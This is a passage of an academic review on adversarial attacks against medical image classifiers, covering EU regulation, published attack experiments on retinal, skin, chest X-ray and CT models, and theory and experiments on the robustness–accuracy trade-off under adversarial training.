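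These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and set an August 2028 deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, a group that has included medical devices. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, reports that the political agreement behind the change also aimed to remove double regulation. Manufacturers may therefore meet some of these requirements through device law instead. The device rules have applied since May 2021 and already require manufacturers to follow the state of the art in information security, but they do not mention adversarial examples.

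Neither the FDA nor the EU has set a perturbation budget, a standard attack or a minimum robust accuracy for medical classifiers. A manufacturer could try to satisfy Article 15 of the EU AI Act with adversarial training, signed images or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, but it would have to argue that its choice was appropriate.

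## Attack experiments on medical classifiers

Researchers can test how easily a medical classifier breaks without hospital access by training one on public scans, perturbing the test images and counting the wrong answers. Dozens of groups have done this since 2018, and most have found that an attacker who has the weights can push an undefended classifier's accuracy almost to zero with changes that people do not notice. Their results differ on how small those changes can be and how much less effective attacks are without the weights.

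### What ε means on a CT scan

On the 400-Hounsfield-unit CT window for the abdomen, a budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by about 1.6 units, compared with about 12.5 units at 8/255.

Scanner noise is about as large as the bigger of these budgets. In a routine abdominal scan, readings from a uniform patch of liver typically have a standard deviation of 10 to 20 units, depending on radiation dose, slice thickness and patient size. If the standard deviation is 12.5 units, two scans of a motionless patient would differ by more than 8/255 at nearly half of their pixels. A perturbation of 1/255 would be several times smaller than the noise.

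A CT classifier has to tolerate this noise to be useful, so whether a perturbation defeats it depends much more on direction than on size. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) compared random and deliberate patterns on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, changing pixels by at most 9 to 15 of the 255 grey levels. Random patterns changed the answer of Inception V3, a standard network, on 3% to 12% of images, while deliberate patterns of the same size changed it on 74% to 90%.

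CT classifiers can also fail under perturbations far smaller than the image noise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites accuracies under attack of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at ε = 0.004 (about 1/255).

### Retinas, chest X-rays and moles

Finlayson and colleagues supported their argument about fraud by attacking three classifiers modelled on the best-known medical systems of the time. One detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist, one detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. Each was a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on public medical images.

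The white-box attack used 20 iterations of PGD with ε = 0.02, which is about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The black-box attack generated adversarial images against a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and fed them to the first.

They also tried adversarial patches, which cover part of the image and can have any colours. They optimised each patch over the whole training set, placing it at random positions and angles, so that the same patch would work on any image. As a control, they pasted in a real image that the model had confidently assigned to the target class.

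The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |
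| Real image as patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

An AUC of zero means that every diseased case scored below every healthy one. The models were more confident in these wrong answers (100% on average) than in their answers on unaltered images (90% to 96%), so a hospital could not catch the attack by sending only uncertain cases to a doctor.

Accuracy understates some of the damage. The black-box attack reversed almost the whole ranking of the skin classifier's scores, leaving an AUC of 0.071, but accuracy was still 37.9% because many scores stayed on the correct side of the threshold. On chest X-rays, the control patch cut the AUC to 0.539, close to guessing, but barely changed accuracy because pneumothorax is rare.

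The black-box attacker in this experiment had a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, a big advantage that an outsider might not have. The patches transferred better than PGD to the X-ray and skin models, but anyone looking at the image would see them, so they are practical only against systems with no human reader.

### Smaller budgets and weaker surrogates

Dong and colleagues ran a wider range of attacks, at four budgets, on ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller relatives of ResNet-50. They trained the networks on two public collections. Messidor has 1,200 retinal photographs in four grades of diabetic retinopathy, and they used 960 for training. ISIC 2017 has 2,750 images of skin lesions in three classes. They also trained networks on a two-class version of each task.

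The experiments used two black-box attacks: Square, which queries the target, and a transfer attack, which runs PGD on a surrogate with a different architecture, MobileNetV2. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Attack | ε | Messidor, 2 classes | Messidor, 4 classes | ISIC, 2 classes | ISIC, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% | 60.0% |
| PGD | 1/255 | 21.3% | 12.5% | 38.4% | 8.9% |
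| | 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 12.8% | 6.7% | 36.9% | 8.5% |
| | 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Square (black-box) | 1/255 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 45.1% | 19.3% |
| | 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| PGD by transfer (black-box) | 1/255 | 47.5% | 41.3% | 59.1% | 58.5% |
| | 8/255 | 10.4% | 18.7% | 21.2% | 38.5% |

Attacking by querying the target model was nearly as effective as attacking with access to its weights. On Messidor, Square did more damage than PGD at 1/255 without using gradients. The transfer attack was much weaker, especially with more than two classes. At 1/255, it reduced the three-class ISIC model's accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.5%. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because the boundaries between several classes are more complicated and differ more between network designs.

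These numbers imply a lower chance of success than Finlayson's for a fraudulent dermatologist, who would have to rely on a surrogate model. Perturbations small enough to be safely invisible often fail to transfer from a different kind of network.

Some of the results also show that a weak attack can easily make a model look more robust than it is. PGD left the two-class ISIC model with 12.5% accuracy at 4/255 and 12.8% at 8/255. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a competent attack can't do worse with it. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 1.6%. The Stabilized Medical Attack, which was designed specifically for medical images, did about as well as AutoAttack, so general-purpose attacks seem to be strong enough for scans. They also run quickly. On one graphics card, PGD took 23 seconds on the Messidor images and AutoAttack took about 12 minutes.

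This benchmark's main weakness is its models. More than 60% of the ISIC 2017 images are ordinary moles, so the three-class model's 60.0% accuracy is no better than that of a program that always answers "mole". Its fragility may be weak evidence about classifiers that work. Dong and colleagues also attacked a chest X-ray model covering 14 diseases, trained on 8,000 images, and its AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.23 at a perturbation size of 1/255.

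### Are scans easier to attack than photographs?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that medical image classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of photographs. They used the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues, again with pretrained ResNet-50s, and raised ε gradually from 0.2/255 to 5/255. PGD and two similar attacks brought accuracy below 1% before ε reached 1/255. They wrote that attacks on photographs often need an ε above 8/255.

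On chest X-rays, PGD cut accuracy from 94% to 0.56% with a perturbation of 0.3/255, less than a third of a grey level. This is strong evidence of how sensitive the model is, but saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the change away. An attacker who has to submit such a file would need to change pixels by at least one whole level.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is texture. They mapped the gradient of the loss over several images and found that some scans had much larger high-gradient regions than photographs. The fine detail in tissue may draw the network's response to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, and each such area gives the attacker more pixels to exploit. They accept that texture is only part of the answer, since many photographs have complex textures too.

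Ma and colleagues consider the second explanation more important, that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was designed to separate 1,000 kinds of object, but spotting one disease may take only a few simple patterns. Scans did produce simpler patterns than photographs in the network's middle layers. The researchers then plotted how the loss changed as they altered individual images in two adversarial directions. It rose steeply for scans and stayed fairly flat for photographs.

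The steep loss plots don't show that network size causes the vulnerability, because a loss that rises steeply after a tiny adversarial step is more or less what it means for a model to be vulnerable. A better test is to train networks of different sizes on the same scans. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) did this and found that, among undefended medical models with similar accuracy, the smaller ones resisted attacks better. This supports the idea that large networks make medical classifiers more fragile. It doesn't show that scan classifiers are more vulnerable to attack than photograph classifiers, because smaller networks might help with photographs too.

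A bigger problem with the comparison is that Ma and colleagues took their threshold of 8/255 from a 2017 paper by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, and did not attack any photograph classifiers themselves. That figure refers to targeted attacks, which have to make the classifier assign a photograph to one chosen class out of 1,000. The attacks by Ma and colleagues only had to produce any wrong answer, which with two classes means crossing a single boundary.

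Other results show a much smaller gap in robustness between medical and natural-image classifiers. On ImageNet, the undefended ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 0% at 4/255, and Goodfellow's group changed GoogLeNet's prediction with a perturbation of about 1/255. Some of Dong's medical models also stayed accurate under larger perturbations than Ma's did. The two-class ISIC model kept more than half of its original accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

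The models also differed in several ways besides the subject of the images:

- **Number of classes.** Ma and colleagues found that extra classes made chest X-rays easier to attack. At 0.3/255, FGSM left 16.3% accuracy with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. By that logic a 1,000-class photograph model should be the easier target, so the class count cannot explain why scans would be more fragile. But the extra classes were lung masses and nodules, which are hard to recognise, and clean accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. The difficulty of the task may matter more than the count.
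- **Resolution.** The scans were 224 × 224 pixels, a standard size for ImageNet, so resolution explains little of that comparison. It could explain a lot of the difference from CIFAR-10, which Ma and colleagues also mention and whose images have 49 times fewer pixels.
- **Pretraining.** The medical models started from ImageNet weights, whereas ImageNet models normally start from random ones. Fine-tuning could leave a network more fragile whatever the new images show.
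- **Dataset size.** The medical models had between 18,438 and 75,397 training images, compared with about 1.3 million for ImageNet. Less data could well make a model more fragile, although the skin model, which had the least, resisted FGSM best. It kept 30% accuracy at 1/255, against 1% to 2% for the other two.

The chest X-ray model may also have been poor before any attack. Ma and colleagues report a clean AUC of 0.61 for it, while Finlayson and colleagues got 0.937 on the same task. Ma and colleagues' model probably reached its 94% accuracy mostly by answering "no finding".

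The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the image domain. A fair test would train the same network design from the same starting point on equal numbers of scans and photographs, with two classes each, and run the same untargeted attack on both. The scan classifier might still be more fragile, and the texture argument gives some reason to expect this. Ma and colleagues did show that the usual recipe for a medical classifier, fine-tuning a big photograph network on some tens of thousands of scans, produces a very fragile one. That matters to a hospital whether or not photograph classifiers are just as fragile. They also found these attacks easy to detect, which is relevant to defences that leave the classifier unchanged.

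### One pattern for every patient

PGD computes a new perturbation for each scan, whereas a universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image. A universal perturbation would suit an attacker with a small device on a hospital cable, who could compute the pattern in advance so that the device only has to add it to each passing scan.

Hirano and colleagues built such patterns by going through the training images one at a time, adding a small FGSM step for each and keeping the total within a limit. They attacked seven network designs on three tasks: classifying seven kinds of skin lesion, classifying four retinal conditions on OCT (a scan that shows the retina in cross-section), and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. With ℓ∞ limits of 9 to 15 grey levels, the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted class changes) was 83% to 90% for skin, 72% to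 75% for OCT and 49% to 80% for chest X-rays.

The OCT result is more serious than the fooling rate suggests. The test set had equal numbers of images in four classes, so a pattern that makes an accurate model give the same answer for every image changes only about 75% of its predictions. Under one such attack, Inception V3 put most of the images in a single disease class. Similarly, two of the networks had fooling rates of only about 50% on chest X-rays, even though they classified nearly every patient as healthy.

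Hirano and colleagues could also choose which class the networks predicted. With smaller patterns, limited by the ℓ2 norm, they made all seven networks classify 95% to 98% of chest X-rays as normal, or 92% to 95% of them as pneumonia.

These results confirm that the same perturbation can fool a classifier on scans from many patients. Universal perturbations also work on the far more varied photographs in ImageNet, so the similarity of scans is not necessarily the reason.

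However, the patterns often fail on networks other than the one they were computed on. When Hirano and colleagues computed untargeted patterns on Inception V3 and tried them on the other six designs, the average fooling rate was about 45% for skin, 10% for chest X-rays and 2% for OCT. Targeted patterns did no better on the other designs than no pattern at all. An attacker with a device on the cable would therefore need to know which network the hospital uses, or steal a copy.

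Retraining Inception V3 on images with universal adversarial perturbations protected it more on OCT images than on skin images. After five rounds, with a new attack in each, the fooling rate fell from 70% to 13% on OCT but only from 92% to 82% on skin.

### Two attack studies from 2026

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) measured transfer on a much larger scale in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, using four medical datasets, seven attacks and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They tested seven networks, some of them convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, and the rest vision transformers, which cut it into tiles and compare all the tiles with one another. They report that transfer attacks succeeded 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks and 91% to 93% of the time between transformers.

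These figures probably have little to do with transfer. Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights, did not fine-tune them on the medical tasks, and counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. A network that has never learned to tell nine types of tissue apart will be wrong on most images even without an attack, and random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time. For transfer between convolutional networks, the success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the perturbation budget grew 16-fold. Most of the errors were probably there before the attack, which is a likelier explanation than Curl and colleagues' conclusion that success is largely independent of perturbation size. Dong's transfer results are better evidence because they start from a known clean accuracy.

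Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attacked classifiers without a pixel budget. They used Stable Diffusion, which turns noise into an image guided by a text prompt. Their method encodes a real X-ray, adds noise, and has the generator rebuild the image using the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word. The attacker uses the classifier's gradient to adjust how the text encoder represents the prompt until the classifier misdiagnoses the rebuilt X-ray. The method then selects the successful candidate closest to the original.

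On the task of detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the attack lowered the AUCs of three classifiers from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. On a task with many diseases, it lowered them from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. The attack had therefore changed what the X-ray appeared to show in about a quarter of the multi-disease images, and a classifier that changes its answer on those is not necessarily wrong.

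Pal and colleagues found their attack stronger than PGD, but their version of PGD was oddly weak. It lowered the AUC of one atelectasis model only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas PGD lowered the AUC of Finlayson's chest X-ray model to zero. They report no control in which the generator rebuilds the X-ray with an ordinary prompt, so some of the drop in performance may come from the rebuilding. The attack needs the classifier's gradients, and they did not test whether it transfers.

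Even so, the approach fits the fraud cases better than a pixel budget does, because an insurer has no original image to compare with the submitted one. A model trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255 is not guaranteed to withstand an image that a generator has rebuilt from scratch.

### From success rates to harm

A white-box test gives an upper bound on the damage small perturbations can do. If PGD reduces a classifier's accuracy to 0% at some ε, an attacker with the same budget and less access can't lower it further. Transfer tests don't give this bound, because an attacker with a better surrogate might do much more damage.

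If an intruder who has the weights of Finlayson's classifier alters 20 mole photographs on their way to it, all 20 answers will be wrong. If the intruder has only the surrogate from that experiment, about 12 wrong answers are expected, including two or three that the model would have got wrong anyway. Both figures depend on the intruder being able to reach the images and no doctor overruling the software.

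Researchers attack every image in a test set because that is the most efficient way to measure a weakness. Their results do not show how likely anyone is to attempt an attack in practice, so a 100% success rate in the laboratory is compatible with no real attacks.

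## What theory predicts about lost accuracy and the need for data

Theorists disagree about why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Some think the most accurate classifier depends on evidence that an attacker can reverse, so a robust classifier has to ignore that evidence. If they are right, the loss will remain however many scans a hospital collects. Others think an equally accurate robust classifier exists but takes more data to learn, so the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Nearly all the proofs concern artificial data simple enough for exact calculation, and they apply to medicine only to the extent that scans fit their assumptions.

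### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In a version with round numbers, each patient has 901 measurements and a label y, which is +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy. The first measurement, the robust feature, equals y for 95% of patients and −y for the rest. Each of the other 900, the weak features, follows a bell curve with mean 0.1 × y and variance 1.

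A single weak feature gives the right answer only 54% of the time, but averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, so it has the wrong sign only when it is off by more than three standard deviations. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can change every measurement by up to ε = 0.2, they can subtract 0.2 from each of a diseased patient's weak features. This moves the features' mean from 0.1 to −0.1 and cuts the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The robust feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

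A cleverer classifier cannot avoid the problem. If p is the reliability of the robust feature and a classifier is wrong about a share δ of clean patients, Tsipras and colleagues proved that its robust accuracy is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A diseased patient whose weak features have been reversed looks exactly like a healthy patient whose robust feature is wrong, so the classifier has to treat the two alike, and there are 19 such diseased patients for every such healthy one. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the exact distribution.

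But the result depends heavily on the size of the attack. At ε = 0.05, the weak features keep half their signal under attack. A classifier that combines them sensibly with the robust feature is right for about 98% of patients under attack and 99.9% without one, so the five-point loss in accuracy almost disappears. For scans, this suggests comparing the perturbation budget with the strength of the faint patterns that a classifier relies on.

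*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, that the attack in this construction does not produce proper adversarial examples. At ε = 0.2, someone who knew the distribution perfectly would also call the altered patient healthy, and would be right about nearly every natural patient with those measurements. This counts as an error only because the altered patient keeps the original label. The same doubt arises when the perturbation budget is large enough to erase a lesion from a scan. Part of the lost accuracy may then come from training the network to give an answer that the altered image no longer supports.

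### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, generalised the idea of a weak feature. They define a feature as any function f that converts an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. In the task above, the average for each weak feature falls from 0.1 to −0.1 under attack, while the average for the robust feature falls only from 0.9 to 0.7.

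To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 photograph, picked a class at random, perturbed the photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. An image that still looks like a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a stricter version, where all the images from one class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that is useful for classifying unaltered photographs.

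Mouton and colleagues found useful non-robust features in five MedMNIST datasets, so this part of the argument applies to scans too. It predicts that accuracy will fall when adversarial training stops a network from using those features, unless the network finds equally informative replacements.

Some adversarial examples have another cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. These bugs do not involve useful features, so fixing one need not reduce accuracy.

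The effect of ignoring non-robust features in medical images also depends on what those features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The equivalent in a scan might be the faint edge of a tumour, and a network that ignored it would lose medical evidence. If the feature is a quirk of one hospital's scanner, ignoring it would reduce accuracy at that hospital but might improve it elsewhere.

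### Two sources of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. For Finlayson's chest X-ray classifier under PGD, the natural error was 5.1% and the boundary error was 94.9%. The 2019 TRADES model on RobustBench has a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 31.8%. The β term in its training loss is meant to reduce the boundary error.

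Robust error splits into natural error and boundary error for every classifier and every kind of image, including medical scans, but this doesn't imply a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. A developer can reduce the boundary error by moving the decision boundary away from correctly classified images. The natural error rises only if the move leaves other images on the wrong side.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which robustness must reduce clean accuracy. Each "image" is a single number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push the number into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The trade-off is severe because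 every positive case is within ε of a negative one.

### Are diagnoses far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness need not reduce accuracy when the classes are well separated. Suppose every image is at least 2r away from every image of another class. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation smaller than r, because the perturbed image is still less than r from the original and more than r from every image of another class.

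Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four collections of photographs and digits. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differed by 0.212 of the intensity range, or 54 grey levels, at the pixel where they differed most. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a separation of only 16 grey levels. The other three collections were also sufficiently separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images. They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and blamed current training methods, which fit the training images much better than new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images.

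The theorem is sound, but the measurement is weak evidence about scans. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. Chest X-rays of two different people will almost always differ by many grey levels somewhere, such as along the edge of a rib, so a collection of scans would probably pass the test for this reason alone. The closest pairs would be scans of the same patient with and without a small lesion, and a dataset will hardly ever contain both.

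A liver lesion may be only 20 Hounsfield units darker than the tissue around it. With a budget of 8/255, which is 12.5 units on the abdominal CT window, an attacker could brighten the lesion by 10 units or darken the same patch of an otherwise identical healthy liver by 10. Both changes would produce the same image, so no classifier can be robust on both scans. At 1/255, or 1.6 units, the two scans stay distinct. The trade-off may be unavoidable at one budget and absent at another, even for the same diagnosis. It also depends on how common such faint lesions are. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that clean, curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

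Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, did measure distances between classes in scans. They took 1,000 images from a dataset and found the ℓ2 distance between the closest pair with different labels. They call the reciprocal of this distance label sharpness. It was typically about 2.5 times higher in seven radiology datasets than in four collections of photographs and digits, so the closest pairs were about 2.5 times closer together. They also trained the same six network designs on equal numbers of scans and photographs, with two classes each. The medical models were still substantially easier to attack, even though this setup removed several of the differences that confounded Ma's comparison.

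Konz and Mazurowski attribute the higher label sharpness to the small size of many abnormalities, since a small tumour is enough to change the label of a breast MRI. Standard positioning may also contribute, because it makes all scans of one organ look alike, whatever the diagnosis. Images with different labels can be closer together and still be far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust under a small perturbation budget, so label sharpness does not show that a trade-off is unavoidable.

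If two radiologists label the same scan differently, the distance between the classes is zero and Yang's theorem does not apply. Even then, robustness lowers accuracy only where a perturbation within ε would change the majority diagnosis. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 over a group of nearly identical scans. A classifier can do no better than give the majority answer and be right 70% of the time, and a robust classifier can do the same if the majority diagnosis stays the same under small perturbations. Radiologists probably disagree most about faint signs, which are also the easiest to add or erase, so some loss of accuracy seems likely, but we cannot infer its size from the rate of disagreement alone.

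Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow classes to overlap. They compare the ideal boundary, where both diagnoses are equally likely, with the boundary that adversarial training would find given unlimited data and no restriction on the boundary's shape. The adversarially trained boundary lies within a constant times ε of the ideal one if the ideal boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. Near the ideal boundary the two diagnoses are almost equally likely, so moving it slightly should reduce accuracy only slightly. This result is compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' construction, in which ε is larger than the signal in each weak feature.

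*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training on Gaussian data loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. This loss can be small, and its size depends partly on ε.

The guarantee of Morris and colleagues is much less useful when data are limited, because it may require as many as 1/ε³ᵈ training examples, where d is the number of measurements per image. With ten measurements and ε = 0.1, that is 10³⁰ examples.

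### How many scans a robust classifier needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a much slower growth in a more specific model. Each image has d pixels, and the average images of the two classes are exact opposites, θ and −θ, with a typical pixel value of about 1 in size. Every pixel also has independent random noise with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. They chose this noise level so that a single training image is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust learning, the number of training images n must satisfy

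c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are unknown constants. With fewer images than the lower limit, no learning method does much better than guessing under attack. With the number at the upper limit, simply averaging the training images, after reversing the sign of those from the second class, gives 99% robust accuracy. These limits apply when ε is at most a quarter of the typical pixel signal but not extremely small.

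Robust accuracy requires the extra images because noise in the weights matters more under attack. For 224 × 224 images with σ = 9, a classifier that uses one training image as its weights has weights that are mostly noise. On clean images, the noise largely cancels over the 50,176 pixels, and accuracy is about 99.7%. Under attack, the effects of the noise add up instead, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is about 1%. Averaging ten training images cuts the noise in the weights by a factor of about three and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

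The growth of the data requirement with √d looks discouraging for high-resolution scans. The square root of the number of pixels is 32 for a 32 × 32 image, 224 for a 224 × 224 image and 2,000 for a 2,000 × 2,000 X-ray. If 500 scans were enough at the smallest size, the formula would give 3,500 at the middle size and about 31,000 at the largest, far more than a hospital with a few thousand high-resolution scans has. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) cites the √d result as one reason why robust models did slightly worse on X-rays from another source.

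These numbers are not a forecast, because the theory does not supply the constants and the 500 is invented. The growth with √d depends on assuming that the noise in each pixel increases with resolution. If the noise stayed fixed, the same calculation would show no growth. The model also describes a task that can be learned from one scan, which is not true of any real diagnosis. It treats pixels as independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a scan mostly show the same tissue, and Konz and Mazurowski found that the effective number of dimensions in an image collection does not change with resolution.

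Schmidt and colleagues also give a case where robustness needs no extra data. If every pixel is either black or white, the classifier can first round each one to black or white, which removes any small perturbation. This helps explain why handwritten digits are so easy to defend. Rounding would not work on scans, where the diagnosis often depends on shades of grey.

### Whether more data closes the gap

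*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every label is correct. In the paper's simplest example, a program learns three weights from one training example that reveals only the third. Like many learning methods, it chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0. Suppose their true values are 1 and 0. An extra example, standing in for a perturbed image, then reveals that the first two weights add up to 1. The program sets both to 0.5, so the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong.

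The first weight is now closer to its true value and the second is further away. If the variance of the second feature is more than three times that of the first, the program's average error goes up. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine each weight separately. If this explanation is right, the lost accuracy comes from having too little data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images.

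They also tested a remedy, robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels the images, and a second network learns to reproduce those labels on both clean and perturbed versions. In linear regression without noise, this removes the trade-off. On CIFAR-10 it improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with plain adversarial training, most of all when labelled images were scarce. This could suit hospitals, whose archives hold many scans that nobody has labelled for research. But the second network would also learn the first one's mistakes, and the first would make more of them if it had few labelled scans to learn from.

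More data can also widen the gap. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied features like the 900 weak ones above. They proved that if ε is larger than the signal in each feature, the gap grows with every extra training example, because ordinary training gets better at using features that adversarial training has to give up. If ε is smaller than the signal, the gap first grows and then shrinks. With a signal of 0.1 and noise of 1, the gap grows up to at least 150 examples at ε = 0.05 and at least 460 at ε = 0.09. With a signal of 0.02 and ε = 0.01, it grows up to at least 3,750, so a dataset of a few thousand scans could still be in the growing stage. However, they measured the gap in a simple training loss, and a wider gap in loss need not mean more wrong diagnoses.

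On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarially trained classifiers shrank with more data. Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite on several image collections. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits, and reduced it when they had many. These results could be consistent if the gap first widens and then narrows as data grows, and the two groups saw different parts of that curve. But in the model of Chen and colleagues, the robust classifier is never better on clean images, so the model cannot explain why adversarial training sometimes helps. Theory does not settle whether adversarial training on a small set of scans will raise or lower clean accuracy.

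The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, again in a simple model, that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test cases but lowers robust accuracy on them. An example is hard here if its signal is smaller than ε. In medicine these would be the borderline scans, which are often where a doctor most wants help.

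## Experiments that measure the accuracy cost on scans

Researchers measure the loss in clean accuracy by training the same network design twice on the same scans, once normally and once adversarially, and testing both versions on unaltered images. Most comparisons on medical data have found a loss, ranging from less than 0.01 of AUC to more than 12 points of balanced accuracy, although clean AUC rose in one chest X-ray comparison covered in the next section. Larger perturbation budgets seem to cause larger losses. The evidence on whether extra scans reduce the loss is mixed, and the best-known report of no loss relies on a part of the network that is probably not robust.

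### Three collections of different sizes

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on three public collections. The smallest has 3,081 slices from 917 knee MRI scans, which the network classifies by whether a ligament is healthy, partly torn or completely torn. The next has 6,691 small patches from 888 lung CT scans, which the network checks for malignant tumours. The largest is CheXpert, with 191,027 frontal chest X-rays. For adversarial training they used ten-step PGD with ε = 0.005 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. This is about 1.3/255, less than a sixth of the standard 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

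On the knee and lung scans, the adversarially trained networks had a significantly lower AUC than the ordinary ones. The gap was smaller on CheXpert. Han and colleagues concluded that adversarial training reduces accuracy mainly when data are limited, which fits the theories that a robust classifier exists but takes more examples to learn.

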